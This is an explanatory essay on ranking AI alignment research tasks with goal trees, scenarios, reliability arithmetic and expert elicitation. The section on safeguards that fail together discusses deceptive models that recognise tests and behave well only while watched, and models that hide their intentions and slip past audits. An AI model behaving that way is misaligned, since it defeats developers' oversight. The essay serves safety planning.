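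How much a researcher's work speeds up AI depends partly on how many others are working on the same problem. If her week speeds up AI no more than that of an average capabilities researcher, one of tens of thousands, the loss is 20 seconds, or about 0.0001 units, which is small enough to ignore. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that the relevant group is often far smaller. In 2022 there were about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and most were about present-day applications. Someone who takes superintelligence seriously tends to choose the problems that matter for building it, which, by the post's guess, leaves only about ten effective competitors. Suppose the researcher is one of ten people working on a problem that accounts for 1% of AI progress. Each week of her work then brings very capable AI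 forward by about 10 minutes and loses 0.0037 units, nearly three quarters of the benefit.

Nobody can estimate such an effect to within ten minutes, so she doesn't know whether the task helps or harms overall. She can still ask whether other people would want to use the result, and what they would use it for apart from alignment. A method that makes existing products 5% better is less worrying than one that makes something entirely new possible. The post argues against refusing all research that has uses outside alignment, because that would leave the field to others, and against ignoring those uses, because that would sometimes help them.

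It also sees little value in doing dangerous research and keeping it secret, partly because secrets quickly lose their value. A reader added that secrecy can leave safety researchers uninformed. He thought many of them had been surprised by systems that let a language model pursue a task over many steps, although some people had expected such systems.

### Political will

Political will is how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. It affects every branch, but unlike productivity it changes some links much more than others. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the possibilities by the amount of political will. The letters A to D do not correspond to the researcher's subgoals.

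| | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years | Slow development down and invest heavily in safety and security |
| Plan B | The American government, which protects the lead of American companies | One to three years | Spend the lead on safety, and guard the models against theft |
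| Plan C | The leading company, with little help from government | Some months | Spend the company's lead on safety before handing the research to AI systems |
| Plan D | A small group inside a company that mostly isn't willing | Very little | Choose cheap measures that the group can carry out itself |

Greenblatt's estimate of AI takeover risk rises at each step from Plan A to Plan D, and is several times as high under Plan D as under Plan A. The plan also affects which work is useful, so a method that takes five years to develop could be excellent under Plan A but worthless under Plan C.

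Even within a single scenario, when a company should pause can depend on the details. For a company in Plan C, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* favours continuing until AI systems are capable enough to take over the safety work. This accepts some risk of losing control of them earlier in order to have more time to make the handover safe. It would consider a different approach to slowing down if the company's methods for controlling its systems would stop working before that point, or if the company had a large lead.

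The researcher can deal with this by drawing one tree per scenario. She keeps it to two, and thinks there is a 20% chance of strong political will and an 80% chance of weak will. These are her guesses for the gain at the root from a week of each task:

| Task | Strong will (20%) | Weak will (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Detector | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| B. Training | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
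| C. Adoption | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

With strong will, managers act on a detector's warnings, and developers install published tests without her help. With weak will, managers ignore most warnings, but developers may still install a test if someone else has done the work. The averages equal the weights in her original tree, so C is still the best task if she has to choose now. But the original tree did not show that C is the worst task in one of the two scenarios. She should switch to A if she comes to believe that strong will is more than about 43% likely.

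She could also try to change which scenario happens. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% with weak political will and 10% with strong political will. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the weak scenario to the strong one would then cut the overall risk by 0.3 percentage points, or 3,000 microdooms, about as much as 60 extra careers would in the simple model of the field described earlier. This estimate is probably too high, because the scenarios differ in more than political will. For example, governments might agree to slow down only after a frightening accident, and the accident itself might teach developers something about safety, so part of the difference in risk would not be due to political will.

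Planning for a bad scenario also makes it easy to forget how bad it is. A researcher who described a plan for developers in desperate circumstances later said he had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover was, because he had spent so much time arguing with people who expected worse.

### Existential risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord faced the same difficulty with a much larger tree, the usual division of existential catastrophes by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI. A war between great powers doesn't fit under any single cause, but it could make several of them more likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls this an existential risk factor. *Existential risk factor*, an encyclopedia entry for effective altruists, defines the term as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it.

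Ord took the idea from public health. Researchers there divide ill health by disease, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, which cuts across cancer, heart disease and many other conditions. In the same way, the contribution of a risk factor f to the probability of an existential catastrophe X is:

Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its lowest level)

For a small change, the matching quantity is the derivative of Pr(X) with respect to f at its present level. If the derivative is positive, f is a risk factor, and if it is negative, f is a security factor. The derivative is a link weight with the sign reversed, because the goal at the root of the researcher's tree is to avoid a catastrophe.

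Ord put the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thought that eliminating great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of it. That is about 1.7 percentage points, more than all the natural risks combined on his estimates. A later estimate put the risk from great-power war before 2100 at 1–2%. It was built up from separate paths, such as a war that kills everyone and a war that leaves the survivors unable to cope with another disaster. It left out international tension that never leads to war, because the overall effect was too uncertain. Tension makes it harder to agree on treaties and encourages the development of dangerous weapons, but it may also encourage better defences and lead countries to adopt more varied policies, so that they don't all make the same mistake.

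*A critique of The Precipice* praises the idea of risk factors but objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability. Eliminating great-power war isn't a task anyone could start this week, and a factor that accounts for a tenth of the risk may be very hard to change. The critique also gives the example of two people who disagree about priorities. One favours work on AI because it is the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and the other favours work on nuclear war because it could come sooner and is also a serious risk factor. It raises the question of how anyone could settle this without choosing whichever consideration suits them. Adding up the paths helps, because it counts a nuclear war's direct effect and its effect through other risks in the same units. The two people may still disagree about the numbers, but neither can count nuclear war's role as a risk factor again as a separate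 reason.

Whether a factor helps or harms can depend on its level. More economic growth might protect a poor and unstable world but speed up dangerous technology in a rich one. Ord thought growth had a small effect in either case compared with direct work on existential risk. A factor that affects every branch can still be a poor thing to work on if each of its paths has a small weight.

### Safeguards that fail together

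Common causes also make safeguards less reliable than they look. Suppose a company has two ways of detecting deceptive models, and each misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, 1% of deceptive models get past both methods. But suppose a tenth of each method's misses have a common cause, such as models recognising that they are being tested and behaving well until the test is over. Both methods then miss the same 1% of deceptive models for that reason. Each misses another 9% for unrelated reasons, and these misses coincide 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% of the time. Together the two methods miss about 1.8% of deceptive models, nearly twice as many as if all the misses were independent.

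Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and in their simplest model a number called the beta factor gives the share of failures with a common cause. Here it is 0.1. It matters more as the company adds safeguards:

| Detection methods | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
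| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The company will miss at least 1% of deceptive models however many detection methods it adds. Adding a fourth method to the existing three would lower the miss rate by less than 0.07 percentage points, while halving the share of common-cause misses would lower it by about 0.49 points. On the tree, the researcher can draw "models don't recognise tests" as a single item connected to every detection method.

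A researcher can check for common causes of failure with data. If two methods each miss 10 of the same 100 deceptive models, and their failures are independent, we would expect both to miss about one of the same models. If they both miss the same five, they are failing for similar reasons. This check only works for the kinds of deceptive model that somebody has built for testing, so it could miss a common cause that appears in more capable systems.

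Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an alignment plan that depends on several safeguards. Developers audit a model with many methods in parallel, including interpretability and unusual prompts. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again, until the model appears well aligned.

If developers repeat training until a model passes the audits, every branch also depends on how often training produces a good model. Suppose the audits catch 90% of deceptive models and never reject a good one. If half of the models that training produces are deceptive, about 9% of those that pass will be deceptive. If only one in twenty is good, that figure rises to about 66%, because the audits are more likely to miss a deceptive model before training produces a good one. Anthropic's plan partly allows for this, since developers are supposed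 to change their approach if they repeatedly fail in consistent ways.

Common causes of failure make an OR goal less likely to succeed, but they make an AND goal, which needs all of its conditions to hold, more likely to succeed. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends on, and says that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, all eight hold 43% of the time. If about half of each condition's failures come from a single cause shared by all eight, the chance rises to about 63%, because more of the failures happen together. The post recommends plans with alternative routes to success, and praises a part of Google's plan that would work if developers can align an early AI system or if its misalignment is easy to spot. That is good advice, provided the alternatives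 don't share a cause of failure. A model that hides its intentions well would defeat both of these routes if the developers judged whether they had aligned it by looking for misalignment.

### Feedback loops

Some factors affect themselves through other items on the tree. Suppose each point of progress on detection impresses a funder, whose money pays for another 0.2 points. Those 0.2 points bring in more money, which pays for another 0.04, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 points. In general, if each point returns k points after one trip around the loop, and k is between −1 and 1, the total is:

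1 ÷ (1 − k)

A loop can also reduce progress. If models learn to evade each new detector, every point of progress might lead to a loss of half a point afterwards. Then k is −0.5, and the original point is worth only about 0.67. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it, so a link weight is useless. The example that worries people most is AI systems that speed up AI research.

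Political will can also create a feedback loop. People are willing to spend more on safety after a visible accident and less after years without one. Work that prevents small accidents may therefore weaken support for preventing large ones, which would make that work somewhat less valuable than its direct path suggests.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) suggests that interactions like these could be the main danger. It contrasts the usual scenario, a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI affect one another and gradually weaken society until it can't recover. If the accumulative scenario is right, a tree with a separate branch for each disruption would make every branch look fairly harmless, because the danger comes from how the disruptions interact.

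The researcher can represent a loop by drawing each item once for each year. Detection this year affects political will next year, which affects detection the year after. All the lines then run forwards in time, so she can add up the paths as before, but she needs another copy of the drawing for every year she includes.

### Redrawing the tree

The most complete remedy is to replace the tree with a network, in which an item can have lines to several items above it. In 2020, the research group Convergence Analysis published diagrams of this kind showing paths to existential catastrophe and ways of preventing them, partly to draw attention to paths that readers might have neglected. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* is part of a more ambitious project to build a model of AI risk and see how changes in its earlier parts affect the outcomes. It saves some work by modelling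 events only up to points of no return, after which a catastrophe is very likely.

A network takes far more work than a tree. A tree with 20 items has 19 links, while a network with 20 items could have up to 190, and somebody has to guess a weight for each. Most of these links would be too weak to matter, but the researcher has to consider them before she can leave them out. A network is also harder to explain to a colleague, who may no longer be able to tell which link he disagrees with.

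The researcher can save a lot of work by moving the shared factor off the tree and writing it beside the root as a multiplier, such as "× productivity", with everything else unchanged. This is accurate if the factor changes every branch in the same proportion. Productivity comes close, though rest might help her writing more than it helps a training run that takes three days regardless. The time left can affect branches less evenly. If the task under B needs 30 weeks before it produces anything, cutting the time from 40 weeks to 20 removes all of its value, while C might lose only half.

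Separate trees for different scenarios are better when a factor changes the order of the tasks, as political will did. Five factors with two possibilities each would require 32 trees, so the researcher should use scenarios only for the one or two factors most likely to change her choice. She also has to give each scenario a probability, because otherwise she will probably plan for whichever one she finds most vivid.

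The plain tree is often good enough. The shared factors mostly cancel out when she compares two tasks that depend on them equally, such as two datasets for the same detector. They also don't matter if the missing paths are too weak to change the order of the tasks. C is ahead of A by 0.010 units a week, so the paths she left out would have to double A's value before she changed her mind. If she can't think of a path anywhere near that strong, she can leave the tree as it is and go ahead with the safety test, preferably after her week off.

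## Getting the weights from human judgement

The researcher guessed every weight on her tree by herself. Nobody has measured how much a point of detection adds at the root, and nobody will before she has to choose a task, so the weights have to come from somebody's judgement. The judgements she gets depend a good deal on how she asks for them.

### Scores on a scale

The simplest way is to ask people to score each item on a fixed scale. Honeywell, an American engineering company, did this with a very large tree in the 1960s, in a project called PATTERN ("Planning Assistance Through Technical Evaluation of Relevance Numbers"). Experts from several divisions wrote a two-volume "scenario" as background, then recorded their judgements on thousands of individual decisions in a "relevance tree" (Sigford and Parvin, 1965).

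Under each goal, the experts divided a total of 1 among the items that served it. Multiplying the shares along a path gave the relevance of the technology at the bottom. A component with 0.1 of a system, which had 0.5 of a mission, which had 0.4 of a national objective, would score 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. The multiplication resembles the chain rule, but the shares aren't derivatives, because they have to add up to 1. Adding a tenth component lowers the relevance of the other nine, although a week of work on any of them achieves as much as before. Honeywell also recorded how far along each technology was and how much it would help other projects, which covers some of what tractability and shared factors measure in the researcher's tree.

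Honeywell's project ended long ago, but the relevance tree survived as a general planning technique. *Revelance Tree*, an entry in an Italian university's handbook, reports that various American corporations and the army adopted it. The handbook recommends only three or four levels, each with its own criteria for choosing.

Alignment has had nothing as big as PATTERN, but O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, collected scores for 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of well-known papers in each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person chose the categories they knew about and marked their agreement with two statements per area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

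- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra money over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on those problems.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the scores and multiplied the two averages to get what they called promise. These are some of the 76 areas they ranked:

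| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
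| 44 | Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 60 | Finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 76 | How training algorithms search for good solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Tests for deception came third, but only four people rated them, and those four had picked the category themselves. The top area would have come sixth if one of the three people who strongly agreed that it was important had answered "neutral". Another 29 areas, including everything on privacy and fairness, had too few raters to rank. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional.

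Agreement among the raters varied a lot. The 16 people who scored the detection of hidden abilities nearly all gave similar answers, with a variance of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. The 12 who scored "building verifiable and robust AI architectures" had variances of 2.63 and 2.97, so their scores typically fell about 1.7 points from the average on a scale only four points long. Some thought highly of that area and others thought it close to useless, so its averages of 3.92 and 3.33 don't reflect a shared mild approval.

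The scores also can't serve as link weights. "Strongly agree" gets a 5 and "agree" a 4, but nobody meant that an area scored 5 would reduce risk by 25% more than an area scored 4. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead, access control would fall behind four areas it now outranks, without anyone changing an answer. A scale from 1 to 5 also can't show differences larger than a factor of five, and the researcher's guesses for progress per week already differ by a factor of 20, from 0.1 points on training methods to 2 on adoption.

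Scores are better for sorting a long list into areas to look at and areas to skip, and the survey's scores have some outside support for this use. In the survey, access control and several other kinds of computer security scored high on importance and low on tractability. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks priorities within AI security separately by importance and cost-effectiveness, and finds a similar split. Its most cost-effective priorities are shared tools and procedures, while its most important ones tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research.

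An earlier survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, covered the policy side. Räuker and Aird wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 and got 107 answers, a response rate of 47%. They asked how people would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention, so they would sit in the middle of a tree. They also asked which goals were missing and what overall plan each person favoured. Rethink Priorities shares the summary of results only on request, so the survey has done less to settle public arguments than its response rate might have allowed. A member of the organisation later warned that the survey came just before ChatGPT and might now seem to have odd gaps.

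### Comparing two things at a time

A ratio is more useful to the researcher than a score, because she can multiply ratios. So she might compare two subgoals by estimating the ratio between what a point on each adds at the root. Suppose she judges a point on B (training methods) to be worth 2.5 points on A (detection), and a point on A to be worth two on C (adoption). A point on B should then be worth five on C, but when she compares B and C directly, she answers 20.

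Her answers disagree by a factor of four, and she can't tell which is wrong. She can spread the correction evenly by multiplying each of the first two ratios by the cube root of 4, about 1.6, and dividing the third by the same number. B is then worth 4.0 times A, A is worth 3.2 times C, and B is worth 12.6 times C, which is consistent, up to rounding. With more items, a computer can place them all on a logarithmic scale so that the distances match her answers as closely as possible. The statistician Jonas Moss discusses the mathematics in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*.

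A factor of four is quite a good result compared with what others who tried this have achieved. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six effective altruism researchers to compare 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. Each person spent an hour or two on this.

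The participants ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. One participant judged the best work to be about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst (5.1 orders of magnitude), and another about four trillion times (12.6). The average ratio was 7.6 orders of magnitude. One participant rated a forum post he had written much higher than the others did, though he placed another of his own pieces near the low end of the group's estimates.

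The participants also contradicted themselves. One person's answers implied that one work was worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. Another took particular care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, yet one work in a pair came out as worth either 10 or 50,000 times as much as the other, depending on which of his comparisons were used. The app didn't allow anyone to rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so the absence of such cycles is not evidence of clear thinking. Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a unit for the value of research, but gave up the idea for the time being.

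The enormous ranges can be defended. One reader pointed out that a stub article on a wiki has perhaps 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, deals with an issue 1,000 times less important, and makes 1,000 times fewer new points, which already multiplies to a factor of 100 billion. He had built a small tree in his head, and others could now question each of its three numbers. Another reader reported having almost no intuition about such comparisons, because most of a work's value depends on whether a few specific things happen afterwards, such as one funder making a better decision.

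In a later informal survey on AI grantmaking, a blogger asked readers with experience in alignment to value various goods against one fixed unit, a training programme producing one more technical alignment researcher of middling quality for that programme. He received 61 responses and kept 50. Most of the people he dropped had failed a comprehension question. The median respondent thought one such researcher was worth as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, though the answers varied widely. The results changed little when he separated policy people from technical people or gave more weight to respondents he trusted.

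Several readers were annoyed that respondents valued improving American AI policy by five percentage points the same as giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million, or gaining 13 technical AI academics. One critic thought this absurdly low for a government that can make binding rules for all the leading companies. Another reader replied that five percent of very little is easy to achieve. The survey had defined the improvement as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th percentile to the 55th, as judged by each respondent. On seeing this, the second reader agreed that it was better defined, but suspected he would still prefer the survey's other option, 32.5 people making good explanatory videos, because he expected policies that close together to have similar effects. The two readers were arguing about how large a change the five points represented, which is the problem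 swing weighting tries to solve.

The base unit had a similar weakness. One reader thought people who fitted the survey's description of a strong technical researcher could differ in impact by a factor of more than 10,000. A comparison with "one researcher" is hard to interpret if respondents have such different researchers in mind.

### Ranges and simulation

With errors this large, the researcher should write a range on each link. Her path through detection has three links. Suppose her guess for each might be three times too high or three times too low:

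| Link | Low | Guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of catch rate per week | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Points on A per percentage point | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Units at the root per point on A | 0.0067 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Units at the root per week | 0.00037 | 0.010 | 0.27 |

The last row is uncertain by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 either way, but the true value only reaches an end of that range if all three guesses are off by the full factor of 3 in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel. To estimate how much, she treats each range as a fixed number of standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, where one link's range extends ln 3, or 1.10, either side of the guess. Independent standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the range for three equal links extends √3 times as far, or 1.90. Converting back gives e^1.90,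 a factor of about 6.7, and a range from 0.0015 to 0.067 units per week.

It doesn't matter whether she thinks of her ranges as covering 80% or 95% of the possibilities, as long as she reads the result the same way. It matters more whether the errors in her guesses are independent. If she is too fond of detection, all three guesses will be too high. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the factor rises from 6.7 to nearly 15.

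To compare tasks, she can have a computer pick a random value from each range, multiply the values along every path, note which task comes first, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose she gives all her links the same threefold ranges, treats them as covering 90% of the possibilities and assumes independent errors. C then comes first about 62% of the time, A 29% and B 9%. She should still choose C if she must choose today, but its two-to-one lead over A justifies much less confidence than it seemed to.

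The simulation can also mislead her by raising the averages. A range from a third of her guess to three times her guess has an average above the guess, because the high values are further from it than the low ones. The average for A, with three uncertain links, rises from 0.010 to 0.020 units a week, and the average for C, with two, rises from 0.020 to 0.031. C's lead shrinks from a factor of 2 to 1.6 only because A has one more uncertain link. If she already meant her original guesses as averages, she should centre the ranges lower.

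In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere estimated the effect of a grant to GovAI, an AI policy research group then at Oxford, first with single numbers and then with ranges. He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most things) before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if it happens at all, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it if it happens in Britain. He guessed that GovAI raises the chance of this going well from 50% to 55%. He reported that the grant reduces existential risk by 0.081%. With ranges, he reported 0.52%, about six times as much.

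Both figures seem to be miscalculated. The first chain is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.16%, twice what Sempere reported, probably because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. The averages of the ranges he wrote down multiply to about 0.05%, a tenth of what he reported. The calculation with ranges therefore gives a lower answer than the one without, mainly because he had become less optimistic about GovAI's influence in the meantime. Readers can find these mistakes because he wrote out every step, which they couldn't have done if he had only said that the grant was excellent. Sempere recommended explicit chains for important decisions because other people can examine the parts.

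When a path needs several things to happen, people are bad at judging the whole path at once, so the researcher has reason to judge each link instead. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability of several events all happening. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event, and overall people greatly overestimated. Even those who stayed within that limit tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

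Multiplying many links can also give a figure that is too low. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an estimate made early in the Apollo programme put the chance of sending astronauts to the moon and back unacceptably low. This discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Six of the seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded, so the estimate was probably much too low. Mild pessimism about each link is enough to cause this. If 20 parts each work 98% of the time, all of them work 67% of the time, but an engineer who cautiously writes 90% for each will get 12%. When the product is far from her overall impression, the researcher should look for the link responsible before discarding either.

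### Asking people separately first

Sempere's grant experiment mainly compared how people value grants under different methods. Six researchers valued the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had made in 2018. They first compared pairs of grants in the app. Then they filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. One participant described the tree as painful to fill in.

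Each participant gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the truth. In many cases, the two ranges one person gave for the same grant didn't overlap. Sempere was very surprised, and concluded that most of the ranges were too narrow. If participants had spent an hour or so using only one of the methods, they would have had no idea how unstable their answers were.

The participants then looked at both sets of their own answers, settled on a best guess, and met for an hour to discuss their differences. Afterwards they divided about 100 units of value among the grants again, and their answers were much closer. For one grant, all six people's ranges overlapped, but this is weak evidence of agreement. One person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which overlaps with almost any other range. Two others gave 48 to 90 and −16 to 54, which overlap only between 48 and 54.

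Sempere took the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy. The participants may have learned relevant facts from one another or deferred to whoever sounded surest. It is hard to tell afterwards which happened, which is a strong reason for everyone to write down a separate estimate before anyone speaks. If five colleagues hear the researcher's figure first, their estimates may just copy hers.

The Delphi method is a formal version of this. People answer separately and usually anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds with European policymakers, researchers and campaigning organisations to find the main tensions in AI governance. They used a Policy Delphi, which looks for disagreements as well as consensus. After his first experiment, Sempere suggested a similar sequence for valuing research, with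 an extra step where people make their own answers consistent before talking to others.

A reader warned that discussion can make funders too cautious, because people may take other reviewers' criticisms more seriously than their praise. Keeping the reviewers' first answers helps to detect this. If they all scored a project well separately but badly after meeting, somebody should ask what the group learned during the meeting.

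The researcher can do a small version of this with two colleagues. Suppose she puts the link from A to the root at 0.02 units per point, one colleague says 0.06 and the other says 0.002. The ordinary average, 0.027, mostly reflects the highest answer. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product) is 0.013, and it treats "three times as much" and "a third as much" as equally large differences. The geometric mean fails if anyone gives zero or a negative number, as Sempere found when some participants thought a grant had done harm. The factor of 30 between her colleagues is more interesting than the average, and they should spend the meeting on that link rather than on the ones where everybody roughly agrees.

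### Missing and divided branches

All of these methods take the branches as given. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested what happens when the branches change. It used a tree of reasons why a car won't start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Others saw the same tree with three branches removed.

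Anyone who noticed the loss should have moved the missing cases to "all other problems". Most of them never got there:

| | "All other problems", full tree | Where it should have gone | Where people put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Experienced mechanics | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The people with the shorter tree assigned the missing cases mainly to the branches they could still see. The mechanics did better, but they too put only half as many cases under "all other problems" as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that more knowledgeable people were less biased by an incomplete tree but still did not fully correct for it.

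Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure what the remaining labels cover and interpret them too broadly, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. All three could affect the researcher. She can't easily think of work that nobody around her does, "detection" and "adoption" can be read broadly, and a tree copied from a respected person seems complete.

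Fischhoff and colleagues also found, in *Fault Trees*, that people considered a branch more important when it was split into two, although it covered the same problems. Adding detail without creating extra branches had only small effects. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later found the same effect with causes of death. Students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths when asked about them as a whole, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

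This is a problem for alignment trees because a specialist in interpretability may draw six branches for it and one for "policy", and then find that interpretability deserves most of the weight, even without meaning to favour it. The surveys are open to the same bias, since whoever writes the list of areas decides how finely to divide each one.

### Checking the ranking

The researcher can start by adding a fourth subgoal, D, called "everything else". She then estimates in how many cases out of 100 the best task for someone like her would lie outside A, B and C. If her first answer is 15, she should also try 30, because the mechanics' figure was half what it should have been. Filling the branch with specific candidates is a better correction. She can draw them from the 105 areas that O'Brien and colleagues listed and the 53 goals from Rethink Priorities, even if she distrusts the scores,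 and from the empty box for restraint beside her root.

Looking for such things takes time that she could spend on C, where she has planned 20 weeks at 0.020 units each. If a week of looking turned up a task 50% more valuable, she would gain 0.010 units in each remaining week, or about 0.2 in total. The search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 10%. If D is anywhere near 30%, searching seems reasonable.

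Next she redraws the tree with different splits. Her weights per point for A, B and C are in the proportion 25 to 62.5 to 12.5. Suppose she divides C into adopting safety tests, adopting training methods and adopting security practices, then shares out 100 points again and gives A 22, B 48 and each part of C 10. C has gone from 12.5 to 30 without any new information, so she shouldn't put much trust in either figure. But C was already her best task at the lower weight, so this split can't change her choice. If C had come first only after she split it, she would have good reason to distrust the result. It also helps to redraw the tree a week later without looking at the old numbers, since her answers may have changed anyway.

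Last, she checks how wrong each link would have to be to change the order. Halving either link under C would bring it level with A, and so would doubling any of the three links under A. She thought each guess could be off by a factor of three, so an error within that range in a single link could put A ahead. B would need four times its present value to catch up with C, which would take errors in at least two links. She can set B aside for now and spend her remaining estimating time on the few links that separate A from C.

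## Revising the tree as conditions change

The researcher chose C (adoption of known methods) because she guessed that a week on it was worth 0.020 units, compared with 0.010 for A (detection) and 0.005 for B (training methods). Even if those guesses were perfect when she made them, some would be badly wrong a year later.

### Why weights change

Her own success is the easiest cause of change to foresee. As she succeeds, the simple installations will run out and her progress on C will slow. Her success can also make other branches more valuable. If her work gets developers into the habit of running outside tests, they are more likely to run her detector, so A gains weight even though she hasn't worked on it.

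Other people's work is harder to notice. She counted ten people working on adoption. If ten more join, an extra week of her time adds 0.1% to the year's work there instead of 0.2%, and C falls to 0.010 units, the same as A. Newcomers can also help her. For example, a group that persuades managers to hold back flagged models makes every detector more valuable.

Outside events, such as a law, an accident or a more capable model, can change many links in a week. If a government made safety tests compulsory, developers would adopt them without her, and C would lose much of its value.

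The same symptom can have any of these causes, and the right response depends on which one it is. If C slows down because she has finished the easy installations, she should move on, but if it slows because a developer's engineers are busy with a product launch, she can wait a month.

### Writing the conditions down first

Someone who has spent three months on a project will usually find a reason to spend a fourth. It helps to decide beforehand what would change the plan. In 2023 an alignment researcher published a list of this kind on LessWrong, after dividing alignment into steering an AI towards a goal and finding a goal that would be safe to give it. The writer asked what would have to happen next if they solved either problem. A solution to steering could leak, or somebody else could rediscover it, before anyone trustworthy had a good goal to use with it. The writer therefore chose to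 work on the goal, and listed what would change that choice:

- If somebody obviously solved one problem, they would move to the other.
- If a global pause really constrained the leading companies, they would lean towards steering, which they thought was harder.
- If new tools greatly improved alignment researchers' abilities, they would drop everything to get the tools, then think again.
- If they learned a new fundamental fact, they would redraw the tree.
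- If they heard that their work was useless or harmful, they would redraw the tree for a minor fault and stop technical alignment research for a serious one that they couldn't easily fix.

Most of these usefully pair an event with a response. But "a new fundamental fact" is too vague to act as a warning, and people could argue for months about whether a problem is "obviously" solved. Conditions that specify a number and a date leave less room for argument.

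People also need a way to find out early that their plan is wrong. In *Theory of change as a hypothesis*, Lynette Bye recommends holding several theories of change lightly and using them to decide what to find out. Her example is a first-year student who cares about climate change and sketches two careers, one writing legislation and one founding a solar company. Neither plan is likely to work as written, but the student now knows that interning at a solar company and shadowing a congressional staffer for a day would both be informative. Someone without a plan would just join the climate club.

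The researcher's plan for C assumes that developers will accept outside help. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they will refuse, which would make C worthless, and that she would find this out only after 20 weeks unless she asked first. Starting C immediately yields 20 × 0.7 × 0.020 = 0.28 units on average. If she spends the first week asking developers, and switches to A if they refuse, she averages 19 × (0.7 × 0.020 + 0.3 × 0.010) = 0.32 units. Asking first is better if the chance of refusal is above about 10%.

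She writes these conditions beside her tree:

| What she would see | When she checks | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| None of the developers she has written to will look at a test | After four weeks | Move to A |
| Less than one point a week on C | Every month | Move to A |
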